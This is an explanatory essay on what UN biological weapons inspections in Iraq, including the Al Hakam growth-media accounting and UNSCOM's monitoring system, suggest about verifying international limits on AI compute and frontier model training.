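# What Biological Weapons Inspections Teach About Verifying Limits on AI Compute and Model Development

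## What inspectors must establish in biology and in AI

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. In arms control the party is usually a state, and the evidence comes from its declarations, on-site inspections, aerial pictures and trade records. Biology is among the hardest fields to verify, because vaccine makers and weapons makers use the same microbes and largely the same equipment. United Nations inspectors struggled with that problem in Iraq between 1991 and 2003. Artificial intelligence is also dual-use, meaning that it has both permitted and prohibited uses, and researchers now propose inspecting its chips, data centres and models. How much the Iraqi experience can help them depends on what inspectors had to establish there and what inspectors would have to establish in AI.

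### A ban that turns on purpose

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in 1975. It has only fifteen articles, and almost every state belongs to it. The UN disarmament office (UNODA)'s overview, *Biological Weapons Convention*, gives the number of states parties as 189.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention commits each party never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents in war or for other hostile purposes.

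The Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes by purpose rather than by a list. Anthrax bacteria are lawful in a laboratory that tests vaccines and unlawful in a bomb. Quantity counts as evidence of purpose, since a vaccine laboratory needs some anthrax but has no use for thousands of litres of it. A purpose test can also cover new technology. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a competition paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, applies the test to gene editing, automated laboratories and pathogens designed with AI, and finds that the convention covers all of them once the purpose is hostile. The drawback is that inspectors have to establish a purpose, which they cannot observe directly.

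Governments never agreed on how to narrow the question. From 1995 to 2001, states tried and failed to add a verification protocol to the BWC through the Ad Hoc Group, whose papers record a split over whether to define the terms of Article I at all. Some delegates thought definitions would effectively amend the convention, while others thought verification could not work without them.

The BWC still has no inspection system. A party that suspects another can call for consultations or complain to the Security Council, but Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, found that states had not settled how either route would work in practice. The treaty's support unit had three staff at the time. Verification later returned to the formal agenda for the first time in twenty years. Delegates debated it in December 2023, and UNIDIR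 (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, judged that many of them were at an early stage of thinking about it. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the parties that the convention provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

A fermenter, the stirred and heated tank in which microbes multiply in a nutrient liquid, can produce vaccine, animal feed or anthrax. The inspectors' own retrospective, UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), states that all production equipment in biology is dual-use and that no feature or marking on it points unambiguously to weapons work. Chemical and missile inspectors had an easier task, because some precursor chemicals and missile parts have no use outside weapons.

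A culture collection proves about as little. In August 1991 Iraq told inspectors that it had imported 103 vials of reference strains. It handed over 90 unopened and said it had used the other 13. These figures don't show how much bacteria Iraq grew, because even one opened vial can start a large stock. Bacteria that divide every half hour multiply about a millionfold in ten hours (twenty doublings) for as long as the nutrients last. UNMOVIC concluded that accounting for all the stock grown from opened vials was virtually impossible.

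Inspectors can establish whether a facility's account of itself is consistent. For a plant that supposedly makes protein for animal feed, they need someone who knows that industry and can judge whether the design, equipment, staffing and budget suit the product. A mismatch is a reason to investigate further, but it falls well short of proof.

### What the inspectors in Iraq could do

Iraq had signed but not ratified the BWC when a US-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in early 1991. The inspectors' authority came instead from the ceasefire terms. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April 1991 and binding under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, required Iraq to accept the destruction or removal of all its biological and chemical weapons, all stocks of agents, and all related research, development, support and manufacturing facilities. Iraq had fifteen days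 to declare the locations, amounts and types of all these items. It also had to promise never to acquire them again and to accept long-term monitoring of its compliance.

The resolution created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to inspect Iraq's biological, chemical and missile capabilities, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled nuclear capabilities. UNSCOM could inspect any site it chose, whether or not Iraq had declared it. The embargo on Iraqi exports was to stay until the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. This put the burden of proof on Iraq, because an unresolved question was enough to keep the embargo in place.

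An exchange of letters turned this mandate into working rules. The Secretary-General wrote on 6 May 1991 and Iraq's foreign minister accepted on 17 May; the United Nations (1991) printed both letters in its *Juridical Yearbook*. They gave UNSCOM the right

- to move anywhere in Iraq without advance notice, with its equipment and vehicles;
- to enter any site or facility, above or below ground, and to inspect any number of them at once;
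- to designate any site whatsoever for inspection or monitoring, declared or not;
- to request, examine and copy any record, and to conduct interviews;
- to take photographs from the ground and from the air;
- to take samples of any kind and send them abroad for analysis;
- to install monitoring equipment.

UNSCOM had to tell Iraq that an inspection was beginning, where it would take place, and who the chief inspector was. But according to UNMOVIC, teams named most sites only when they reached the gate. They gave short notice before installing cameras, and longer notice when Iraq had to supply diggers and crews for an excavation.

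These rights were unprecedented, but Iraq did not always comply with them. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* notes that on 18 April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme. In late June, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying nuclear equipment. In August, the UN Security Council condemned Iraq's violations in *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)* and demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", which Iraq had already granted on paper.

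### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a fixed pattern of arithmetic with many billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a developer needs AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. The developer houses thousands of these chips in a data centre with a large power supply, cooling and very fast links between the chips.

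The training run is the computation that sets the weights. The chips pass a batch of text or other data through the network and measure how far its output is from the target. They then calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error, make those changes, and move to the next batch. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging these corrections, which is why the links between them matter so much. Developers usually begin with a long general phase called pre-training, followed by further rounds, called post-training, that shape the model's behaviour and improve particular skills.

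Training produces a file of weights, which anyone who obtains it can copy. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. It doesn't change the weights and needs much less traffic between distant chips than training does, but it can run on much the same hardware.

The word "compute" covers both the processing capacity of the chips and the number of operations they perform. For a training run the arithmetic is simple:

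operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a training run must be declared, monitored or forbidden. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A training run on 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would exceed this threshold if it ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of peak, for a total of about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, gave 5,000 such chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount of compute, and warned that several sites of this size could carry out one large run between them.

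### What an AI agreement might limit

If an agreement limited who holds AI chips, inspectors would have to establish how many exist, where they are, and that none have been moved elsewhere. They would not have to judge anyone's intentions. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version, in which inspectors count chips and mount cameras in data centres, and a high-tech version, in which the chips themselves report their location. Both would depend on a register that tracks chips from the factory onwards.

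A limit could instead apply to what the chips compute. Like a fermenter, a data centre full of declared chips can be put to permitted or forbidden use. It can serve customers' queries this month and train a forbidden model the next, and look the same from outside the building. Inspectors would have to establish the workload, meaning the computation the chips are carrying out, without taking the owner's trade secrets.

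States might also agree not to build models with certain abilities or not to pursue certain lines of research. Inspectors would need to know what a model can do, whether the model they tested is the one in use, and whether another copy exists elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart address only part of this problem, the authenticity of model evaluations, and they call the science of evaluation immature. Limits on research are even harder to verify, because a better training method can fit in a few pages of notes.

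The choice between these objects also determines how closely an AI agreement would resemble the BWC. Under a compute threshold, a training run above the limit is a violation whatever the developer's purpose, which should make judgements easier than they were in Iraq. But states care about danger, and the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for it, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. Better algorithms let developers get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate proxy over time. The BWC's test, by contrast, specifies exactly what the parties fear but gives inspectors very little to measure.

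As of early December 2026, no international agreement that verifies limits on AI compute or model development is in force. The closest development in the news is a proposed US-China alert system, which would not check any limit. After the US Treasury Secretary and China's Vice-Premier met in September, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two countries had agreed to keep talking and had proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) found that hopes for any global approach rested on the same two governments. Verification between them remains a research topic, and Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) took it up in late November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers.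 Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the verification approaches they surveyed needed years of development, although physical access to data centres could often stand in for missing technology.

### Missed violations and false accusations

Any verification system can miss a violation (a false negative), which lets the cheater gain while the others keep to their limits. It can also accuse a party that has complied (a false positive), which punishes that party for something it didn't do and gives it a reason to leave the agreement.

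With a given body of evidence, reducing false alarms tends to increase missed violations, and vice versa. Suppose that 5 sites out of 1,000 are cheating, and that a test flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of the honest sites. It will flag four or five cheats and about fifty honest sites, so only about one flagged site in twelve is cheating. If inspectors demand stronger signs before raising an alarm, the test might flag only 0.5 per cent of honest sites but half of the cheats. About one flagged site in three would then be cheating, but half of the violations would go unnoticed.

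The better solution is to apply a second test of the same quality to every flagged site. About six in ten of the sites that fail both tests will be guilty, and the two tests together will still catch four in five cheats. This works only if the tests fail for unrelated reasons, and a state running a deception campaign will try to defeat both with the same cover story. Drawing on experience in Iraq, UNMOVIC similarly warned that samples can mislead in either direction and advised inspectors to combine them with interviews, financial and procurement records, and a study of who worked for whom.

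Early on in Iraq, governments gave UNSCOM the names of suspected biological weapons sites. None of the sites it inspected on those tips turned out to have been involved, and the tips did not include three plants that had made biological agents.

Inspections can leave considerable doubt, neither clearing a party nor proving a violation. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organisations, therefore describes BWC verification as a process for judging compliance rather than a pass-or-fail test. How much doubt is tolerable depends on its consequences. Doubt about Iraq meant that the embargo continued, while doubt between two rival AI powers could lead one of them to quietly resume training.

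### When a lesson from Iraq applies to AI

Iraq is a single, unusual case, so people can easily draw almost any lesson from it. A finding from the inspections applies to AI only if the mechanism that produced it also exists in AI.

Seed stocks are a fairly good analogy for model weights. Inspectors could not fully account for Iraq's cultures because one vial can be grown into any number of others. Model weights are even easier to copy, so counting the known copies cannot show that no others exist. The match is still partial, because a vial needs a fermenter and nutrients before it yields a weapon, while a copied model needs chips before it does anything.

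Soil sampling carries over less well to AI. In 1996 inspectors could still find raised levels of anthrax spores at a dump site where Iraq said it had destroyed its stocks in 1991, because the spores survive for years in the ground. A finished computation leaves no such residue. A chip's working memory is erased when the power goes off, so an inspector who arrives five years later will find only the records that somebody chose, or was obliged, to keep.

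## Al Hakam and the missing growth media, 1991 to 1995

Al Hakam was Iraq's main plant for producing biological warfare agents. UN inspectors toured it in September 1991, but their samples came back negative and they could not prove their suspicions. They later worked out that Iraq had bought far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995, Iraq admitted what the plant had been for.

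### A plant without foreign witnesses

Iraq built Al Hakam between March and December 1988, in the desert about 60 km south-west of Baghdad. UNMOVIC thought Iraq had learned from its chemical weapons complex near Samarra, whose real purpose became known because foreign companies had largely designed and built it and had staff on site. At Al Hakam, Iraq used no foreign contractors, classified the location and ordered equipment in the names of other Iraqi organisations. When foreign suppliers could not get export licences for the large fermenters it wanted, it took a line of fermenters from Al Kindi, a veterinary vaccine plant near Baghdad.

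The secrecy lasted through the 1991 war. The Technical Research Centre, which began as a branch of the security service, ran the weapons programme at five sites. Coalition aircraft attacked only one of the five, Salman Pak, and Al Hakam was undamaged. The aircraft also bombed a baby milk factory and Al Kindi on suspicion.

The tips that governments gave UNSCOM after the war were no better. Some pointed to possible underground structures, but none identified any of the three sites that had produced agents: Al Hakam, the foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and the agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah. Two of the three were genuine civilian facilities, so aerial pictures would have given an analyst little reason to pick them out.

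### Four months to clean up

The Security Council adopted its disarmament resolution in early April 1991, and the first biological inspection team reached Iraq in August. In the meantime, according to UNMOVIC, Iraq cleaned every site that had produced agents, removed records, rearranged equipment, and decontaminated and renovated buildings. Officials also rehearsed answers to the questions they expected, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

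As part of its cover story, Iraq admitted to the first inspection team on 2 August 1991 that it had run a military research programme at Salman Pak, but said the programme was modest and had been abandoned before producing anything. It supported this account with ten research papers, which it had edited to show only certain aspects of the work.

In May 1991, Iraq declared Al Hakam as a civilian plant that would make vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal feed made of microbes grown in bulk. This was a clever cover, because a feed plant needs fermenters and the inspectors would expect to find them there.

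When inspectors came to Al Hakam in September, Iraq showed them a fake laboratory and introduced Nasser Hindawi, an expert on single-cell protein, as the director. Hindawi was really an adviser to the weapons programme. He became director only the following April, and Iraq removed him a few weeks later. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* recounts a 2003 CNN interview in which Hindawi said that he had been ordered to call the plant peaceful, and that "the inspectors were not fooled".

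### What the inspectors saw, and what they inferred

The inspectors noticed a good deal at Al Hakam. Their report of September 1991 describes several air-defence units around the perimeter and buildings that looked like bunkers. The different areas of the plant were unusually far apart. Iraq had built the plant in a great hurry, in isolation and secrecy, and had equipped it from other sites. The business case for making animal feed there was weak. The inspectors suspected that Iraq had planned Al Hakam as the next stage of a weapons programme, but they had no evidence that it had ever made an agent. Inspectors returned once in 1992 and once in 1993, each time to only part of the site, and regular monitoring started in 1994.

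The negative samples counted in Iraq's favour. The team had taken several from different pieces of equipment, and a single national laboratory outside Iraq had analysed them. But Iraq had scrubbed the equipment because it expected sampling. In 1996, inspectors still found anthrax spores in the ground at the Al Hakam dump site. If Iraq's dates are right, the spores were already there when the first team visited.

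*Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work*, by the inspectors' successor body, UNMOVIC, concludes that samples from the surroundings could have improved the chances of detection, though the methods of the time might still have missed the traces. Because of a dispute over nerve-agent samples, UNMOVIC later made it a rule to send every sample to at least two laboratories and keep a portion of each.

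The inspectors also had doubts because Al Hakam had very little containment, meaning barriers such as sealed rooms and filtered air that keep dangerous microbes away from staff and neighbours. They wrongly assumed that nobody would grow dangerous microbes in such a place. UNMOVIC counts these inspectors among the best in their field. It attributes their mistake to judging the plant by the safety practice of developed countries and expecting a more advanced programme than Iraq had. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contamination.

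The inspectors' reasoning was also somewhat circular. UNMOVIC notes that they found it easier to think the plant unsuitable because they had no evidence that Iraq had gone beyond research, but most of that evidence would have been at Al Hakam itself. The first teams had to collect facts and judge them at the same time. UNMOVIC later recommended separating the two jobs, so that someone could assess each site against everything known about the wider programme.

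The feed business might have revealed the plant's real purpose sooner. UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a longer history of the programme, lists Al Hakam's declared output of protein from brewery waste as 4.4 tonnes in the last three months of 1992, 9.8 tonnes in 1993 and 6.1 tonnes in the first eleven months of 1994. Meanwhile, Iraq was constructing buildings for a unit to make about 500 tonnes a year. The plant also made a biological pesticide. Many batches failed their quality tests, farmers disliked the product, and Hindawi later said it had not been profitable. UNMOVIC suspects that the expansion was itself part of the deception, since it kept the staff together and in practice.

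Poor results prove little, however, in a country under embargo. Iraq could attribute them to shortages of brewery waste and spare parts, both of which may have been real. Inspectors needed a discrepancy that Iraq could not blame on sanctions.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of bacterial food

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all its information and tried to draw up a material balance for Iraq's equipment and growth media, the nutrients on which laboratories and factories grow bacteria. It compared what Iraq had acquired with what Iraq could show it had used, kept or destroyed. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, FAS's compilation of the commission's reports, records that a government purchasing office called TSMID imported nearly 39,000 kg of media in 1988 alone. A 1986 directive had made this office "the civilian cover" for the Technical Research Centre.

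Iraq replied in March 1995 that the media were for the Ministry of Health, whose hospitals used them to diagnose infections, and that the size of the order had been a one-off mistake. UNSCOM could test this explanation with simple arithmetic.

- Iraq's own declarations put its hospitals' total consumption of such media at less than 200 kg a year. At that rate, 39,000 kg would have lasted at least 195 years.
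- The manufacturer guaranteed the media for four to five years. Hospitals could have used at most 1,000 kg in that time, so about 97 per cent of the purchase would have gone out of date on the shelf.
- Media spoil quickly once someone opens the package, so hospitals normally receive them in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg. These came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. One large drum held at least six months' supply for every hospital in Iraq.
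- Hospitals need many types of media. TSMID had bought only a few of them in bulk, and these did not include the types that hospitals use most.

An official's carelessness might explain any one of these facts, but it is hard to imagine a mistake that would explain all four. The balance also let inspectors use quantity as evidence of purpose. It showed that the declared use was false and that somebody had probably been growing bacteria on an industrial scale, though it could not show what Iraq had made from the media.

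Iraq had anticipated the problem. In June 1991 it moved leftover media to Kimadia, the state company that supplied hospitals, together with forged import papers. Someone later wrote an inventory card giving 1989 as the date of arrival. In 1992 officials asked regional health departments to sign fake receipts for media that the weapons programme had already consumed. The receipts recorded deliveries to outlying regions where there had been riots, so that nobody could trace the deliveries.

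### Why the totals differ

Accounts of the growth media give several different totals. Most of the differences arise because the figures count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Nearly 39 tonnes | TSMID's imports in 1988, as UNSCOM knew them in early 1995 (FAS) |
| Over 40 tonnes | Imports in 1988 that Iraq later acknowledged; it left out at least another 0.6 tonnes (UNSCOM) |
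| 42 tonnes | All imports before 1991 (The Trench) |
| 22 tonnes | Unused media that inspectors found at several sites; UNSCOM supervised the destruction of this amount in 1996 |
| About 20 tonnes | The difference between 42 and 22, which Iraq at first said its hospitals had used |
| About 2.2 tonnes | The minimum still missing in 1999, after UNSCOM had allowed for most of the use and losses that Iraq by then claimed |

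The missing amount fell from 20 tonnes to 2.2 because Iraq changed its story and now said that the weapons programme had consumed much of the media. Inspectors had not tracked down the other 18 tonnes. UNSCOM had little faith in the new figures because Iraq had no records of consumption. Iraq had worked backwards from the amounts of agent it claimed to have made, which were themselves estimates.

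The declared figures also fit together suspiciously well. For the four main types of media, Iraq said that it had acquired 32,160 kg, used 13,213 kg, lost 923 kg and had 18,023 kg left. The last three figures add up to 32,159 kg, one kilogram less than the amount acquired. Such a close match would be remarkable even with good records, and Iraq claimed to have burned the programme's records. For peptone, one of the four types, UNSCOM thought the declared loss of 705 kg was "a calculation designed to bring the material balance to zero". Iraq blamed most of that loss on thieves who had broken into a school where it stored supplies during the war, but UNSCOM had reason to believe that no media had ever been there.

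Even the figure of 22 tonnes, for media that inspectors could examine directly, was uncertain. Iraq had opened most of the containers of some types, many labels were wrong, and some of the contents probably came from outside the weapons programme. UNSCOM destroyed between 200 and 470 kg of peptone, depending on which labels were correct. The commission called the imports "the only fixed point" in the calculation, but it might not have known of every order.

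By March 2003 inspectors put known imports of growth media at about 43 tonnes. They judged that the overall account balanced to within a few per cent, which could still be more than a tonne, and two ingredients remained poorly explained. The material balance was therefore very useful for exposing a story that was wrong by a factor of nearly 200, but much less useful for proving that no growth media were left.

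### Records that Iraq did not hold

Inspectors could rely on the import figures because the best evidence for them lay outside Iraq. They found original packaging in Iraq, used it to identify the supplier, and got from the supplier the types and quantities it had sold. The seller, the banks, the shipping company and the customs offices along the way all keep records of such a purchase. Iraq could burn or forge its own copies, but it could not alter those held by others. Across Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 foreign bank branches.

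Iraq also did not know which papers the inspectors had already seen, so any false figure might contradict an invoice in UNSCOM's files. In many cases this uncertainty led Iraq to volunteer the names of suppliers the inspectors had never heard of.

Governments gave inspectors far more useful information about trade than about suspicious buildings. A tip about a building is usually someone's inference about what goes on inside, but a seller has commercial reasons to record exactly what it shipped, even when the buyer has lied about the use.

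The method had weaknesses. Some governments and companies refused to reveal how much they had helped Iraq, and others handed over their most sensitive data only once they trusted the inspectors to keep it confidential. Iraq bought some goods for cash or through chains of brokers with false certificates, which made the purchases harder to trace. UNSCOM did not discover the 39 tonnes until late 1994, more than three years after its first biological inspection.

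Foreign records also cover only goods that cross a border. Iraq said it had bought some media locally but provided no documents for these purchases. By early 2003 it was researching how to make its own. Inspectors found no evidence of large-scale production, but they thought Iraq could develop the capability to supply a weapons programme. If Iraq made its own media, inspectors would have no foreign supplier's records to check, and a future material balance would lose the only figure they could confirm independently.

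### The July admission and the August defection

UNSCOM added to the evidence from the growth media by interviewing more than 50 Iraqis after the autumn review. In February 1995 it confronted Iraq with its conclusions, and Iraq denied all of them. Iraq's formal declaration in March described a defensive research effort by ten people, and UNSCOM saw no point in starting to verify it. In April the commission told the Security Council that Iraq had not accounted for the material it had acquired.

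Iraq then indicated that it would say more about biology in late June or early July if by then it saw progress towards an end to its isolation. On 1 July 1995 it admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied having put them into weapons. The embargo gave Iraq a reason to replace its earlier account, which the growth media had already made untenable.

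UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new account of production and media use until it seemed to explain the missing tonnes. Confronting any party over a discrepancy carries this risk, because once the party knows the size of the gap, it can admit to just enough to account for it.

Iraq formally submitted this version on 4 August. Within days Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country. On 17 August Iraq told UNSCOM to disregard the declaration and gave a very different account. It now said it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, worked on additional agents, and used more sites, including Al Fudaliyah and Al Dawrah. Inspectors had visited Al Dawrah repeatedly and judged it to be a legitimate vaccine plant. Iraq also handed over a large cache of documents from a chicken farm and said Kamel had collected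 them.

Inspection therefore deserves the credit for exposing production at Al Hakam, which Iraq conceded more than a month before the defection. The two other production sites came to light only after the defection. It is less clear how much the inspectors knew about weapons. According to FAS, a 1996 UNSCOM report states that when the commission confronted Iraq in February 1995, it had already reached the "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had produced biological weapons. UNMOVIC's later histories say only that the evidence by 1995 pointed to bulk production and "possibly" to weapons. Their version is probably closer to what the inspectors could have defended at the time, because the 1996 report came out after Iraq had confessed, when it was easier to be certain. Inspectors had handled some of the biological bombs in 1991 and mistaken them for chemical ones.

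### Could Iraq have hidden the programme?

In its paper on lessons learned, UNMOVIC concludes from this history that even the most clandestine biological weapons programme "cannot be hidden in its entirety from a comprehensive inspection regime".

Taken literally, the claim sets a very low bar, because Iraq admitted to military research at Salman Pak on the first day of the first biological inspection and so never hid the whole programme. But it hid the most important part for four years, in a plant that inspectors had visited. UNSCOM itself was more critical, writing in 1999 that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it until August 1995, and that it had been forced to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council.

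The claim is also far too general for its evidence, which comes from inspectors assessing their own record in a single country. A programme that escaped detection altogether would not appear in any list of cases. Iraq was also an unusually favourable place to look. It had lost a war, an embargo gave it a reason to answer questions, and it had to accept inspectors with unprecedented rights of access. It had also bought almost all of its growth media abroad, most of it in a single year. A state that bought less at a time, or made its own, would have left a much smaller discrepancy to find. The same UNMOVIC paper concedes that an active deception campaign minimises the chance of finding hard evidence.

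A year or so later, UNMOVIC made the narrower claim that Iraq "could not completely hide" its programme under a comprehensive and intrusive inspection regime. The record supports this claim. Because inspectors could keep returning and had trade records that Iraq did not control, Iraq eventually could not maintain its cover story for a large programme. The inspectors achieved this without any positive samples from Al Hakam or help from the tips.

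The delay could have had serious consequences, because Iraq kept the plant, much of its equipment and a core of its specialists together until 1996, when it demolished Al Hakam under UN supervision. As far as anyone has established, Iraq produced no more biological agents there after 1991.

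## Civilian plants turned to weapons work, and the monitoring that followed

Iraq built Al Hakam for weapons and then had to invent a civilian purpose for it, but its weapons programme also used two existing civilian sites, the foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and the agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah. Inspectors learned about the weapons work at these two sites only when Iraq admitted it in August 1995, four months after UNSCOM had begun permanent monitoring of biological sites across the country. The Trench calls that monitoring system the only case of international monitoring in the field of biological weapons.

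### Two plants that needed almost no changes

A foreign company built the Al Dawrah plant in the south-western suburbs of Baghdad in the late 1970s and early 1980s and handed it over ready to run. The plant was designed to make vaccine against three strains of foot-and-mouth disease found in Iraq. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Technical Research Centre took over the plant to increase its own output of biological agents. Staff stopped making vaccine, produced botulinum toxin, the nerve poison that causes botulism, and researched three viruses, including camelpox.

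At Al Fudaliyah, about 15 km north-east of Baghdad, the programme made aflatoxin, a poison that certain moulds produce. The work needed very little equipment and no significant changes to the buildings. According to UNSCOM, Iraq later declared that it had produced 2,200 litres in small glass jars.

Inspectors visited Al Dawrah between September 1991 and 1995. They recognised that it could make biological agents, but concluded that it was a genuine vaccine plant because they saw no change to its original design. UNMOVIC's paper on lessons learned states that Iraq had made no such change, but UNMOVIC's 2006 summary mentions several partitions that Iraq had installed to separate the weapons area from the vaccine area. Even if inspectors had noticed the partitions, they might not have found them suspicious, since a vaccine plant has innocent reasons to keep its areas apart.

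Al Dawrah could make toxin with very minor adjustments, so finding the plant unaltered was only weak evidence of innocence, though a redesign would have been good evidence of weapons work. Iraq had also used the plant for weapons work for only a few months, and had stopped and cleaned the site by the time the first team arrived, so inspectors were looking for traces of past work.

Sampling was the most obvious way to look for such traces, but inspectors did not extensively sample the equipment at Al Dawrah before 1995 and took no samples at Al Fudaliyah, which they did not suspect. UNMOVIC considers extensive sampling the main technical tool that could have exposed such plants. It might still have failed, as more limited sampling did at Al Hakam.

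### When repeated visits add up

UNSCOM designed its monitoring on the assumption that time was on its side, because the probability of detecting a violation would keep growing as inspections continued. There is a simple formula behind this idea. If each visit has a probability p of detecting a violation, the probability that n independent visits all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one visit detects it is therefore

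1 − (1 − p)^n

Weak inspections can apparently add up to a strong system. If each visit has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation, ten visits will all miss it about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10), so together they will detect it about 89 per cent of the time.

But the formula works only if the visits fail independently of one another. At Al Dawrah, successive teams assumed that a converted plant would look converted. If that assumption is false, every visit fails for the same reason.

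As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all illicit conversions visibly change the plant and half do not. If inspectors look only for visible changes and have a 40 per cent chance per visit of noticing one, a single visit has on average a 20 per cent chance of detecting a conversion. Ten visits would detect over 99 per cent of the visible conversions but none of the others, or about 50 per cent in total, and another ninety visits would add almost nothing.

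Adding a different method, such as sampling, would help much more. If a single round of sampling had a 50 per cent chance of detecting either type of conversion, it would raise the overall chance of detection from about 50 to about 75 per cent.

When a violation is already over, p may fall from one visit to the next, because staff at a working plant go on washing, repairing and replacing equipment. Inspectors' earlier judgements can also affect later visits. The file that UNSCOM later kept on each monitored site included the findings of previous inspections, which helped new teams get started but could also lead them to repeat a mistake.

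### How the monitoring system worked

The Security Council approved a plan for long-term monitoring in October 1991, but Iraq refused to acknowledge it until November 1993. Full biological monitoring began on 4 April 1995, after a four-month interim phase. Monitors had to check that Iraq did not divert permitted equipment, materials and staff to weapons work. Separate teams continued to investigate the old programme.

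Monitoring started with a baseline record of what each site had and did, so that inspectors could measure later changes against it. Yang, a Chinese microbiologist who served as an inspector in Iraq in 1998, writes in *Biological Inspections in Iraq* that visiting experts surveyed more than eighty sites between April and September 1994. UNSCOM then wrote a protocol for each site, with maps, a description of its equipment and activities, an assessment of how it could be misused, and instructions for inspecting it.

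Inspectors could not watch every site equally closely, so they sorted the sites into four categories. In 1995, according to FAS, the system covered 79 sites, with 9 in category A, which received the most intense monitoring, 15 in B, 10 in C and 45 in D. The category depended on a site's technical capability, how easily Iraq could convert it, its current work and any known role in the weapons programme. By January 1999 the list had grown to more than 250 sites, including breweries, dairies, universities and hospitals.

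Iraq had to submit declarations for 91 of these sites every January and July. Some important sites also reported monthly on things like staff numbers, water and electricity use, laboratory animals, stocks of microbes, and materials received. These figures gave inspectors several ways to check a site's account of its work. For example, if a plant used much more electricity without making more of its declared product, inspectors could ask why.

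Inspectors attached tamper-evident, bar-coded tags to important equipment and recorded each item's location, origin and history. They had tagged 893 items by 1997 and 1,335 by 1998. Iraq had to notify the inspectors if it moved or modified this equipment.

The *Summary of Known UN-Tagged Equipment*, an annex to a report by the US-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 war, lists, for example, a 20-litre shaking incubator in room 202 of building 18. It gives the incubator's past, present and future use as research on breaking down hydrocarbons, and its status after the war as "Not Found". Inspectors can use a tag to establish that a machine is missing, but not where it went or what anyone did with it.

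Inspectors used cameras to monitor some sites with fermenters and reviewed the tapes for unusual activity. UNSCOM considered cameras only a secondary tool in biology, because footage of a working fermenter does not show what is growing inside. It planned to add sensors for temperature, movement and light, which could record how often a plant ran and for how long. Inspectors could then compare these records with the plant's declared output.

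Cameras were more useful for monitoring missile production. UNSCOM chose about fifty "check points", stages that critical parts had to pass through, such as the shaping of combustion chambers. Watching these stages let inspectors estimate how many missiles Iraq could build. Biology had no equivalent bottleneck, as the glass jars of aflatoxin illustrate.

UNSCOM relied mainly on people. A resident biological team of about ten experts worked from a centre in Baghdad and made most of its visits without notice. They checked tags, records and culture collections, and talked to staff about their work. UNSCOM also used aircraft to photograph the sites and look for new ones.

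### Following goods across the border

The last part of the system covered trade. Inspectors had pieced together Iraq's growth-media purchases years after Iraq made them. Under a mechanism the Security Council approved in March 1996, inspectors would learn of purchases of sensitive goods as they happened.

The exporting country's government had to report each sale to Iraq to a joint office of UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency in New York, and Iraq had to report its imports separately. Inspectors in Iraq checked that the goods had reached the declared customer and recorded their stated purpose. The resident team then monitored their use. Inspectors could have an item destroyed if nobody had reported it and Iraq could not adequately explain it.

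Because two reports were required, Iraq could not hide a purchase just by omitting it from its own declaration. A smuggler or an uncooperative exporting government could still defeat the arrangement. Some honest governments also had trouble with it, because the lists included items that no other arms control regime covered and some descriptions were unclear.

UNMOVIC credits the mechanism with providing "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq did not divert imported dual-use goods. But the mechanism never operated under normal trade. Because of sanctions, it handled mostly goods for humanitarian programmes, and UNSCOM expected much more work if the Security Council lifted the sanctions.

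### What inspectors found and what it cost them

Inspectors found many irregularities but no new weapons work. Several years after monitoring began, the biological team was still discovering equipment, materials and whole sites that Iraq should have declared. It also repeatedly found that reports submitted by Iraq's liaison office differed from the originals kept at the sites.

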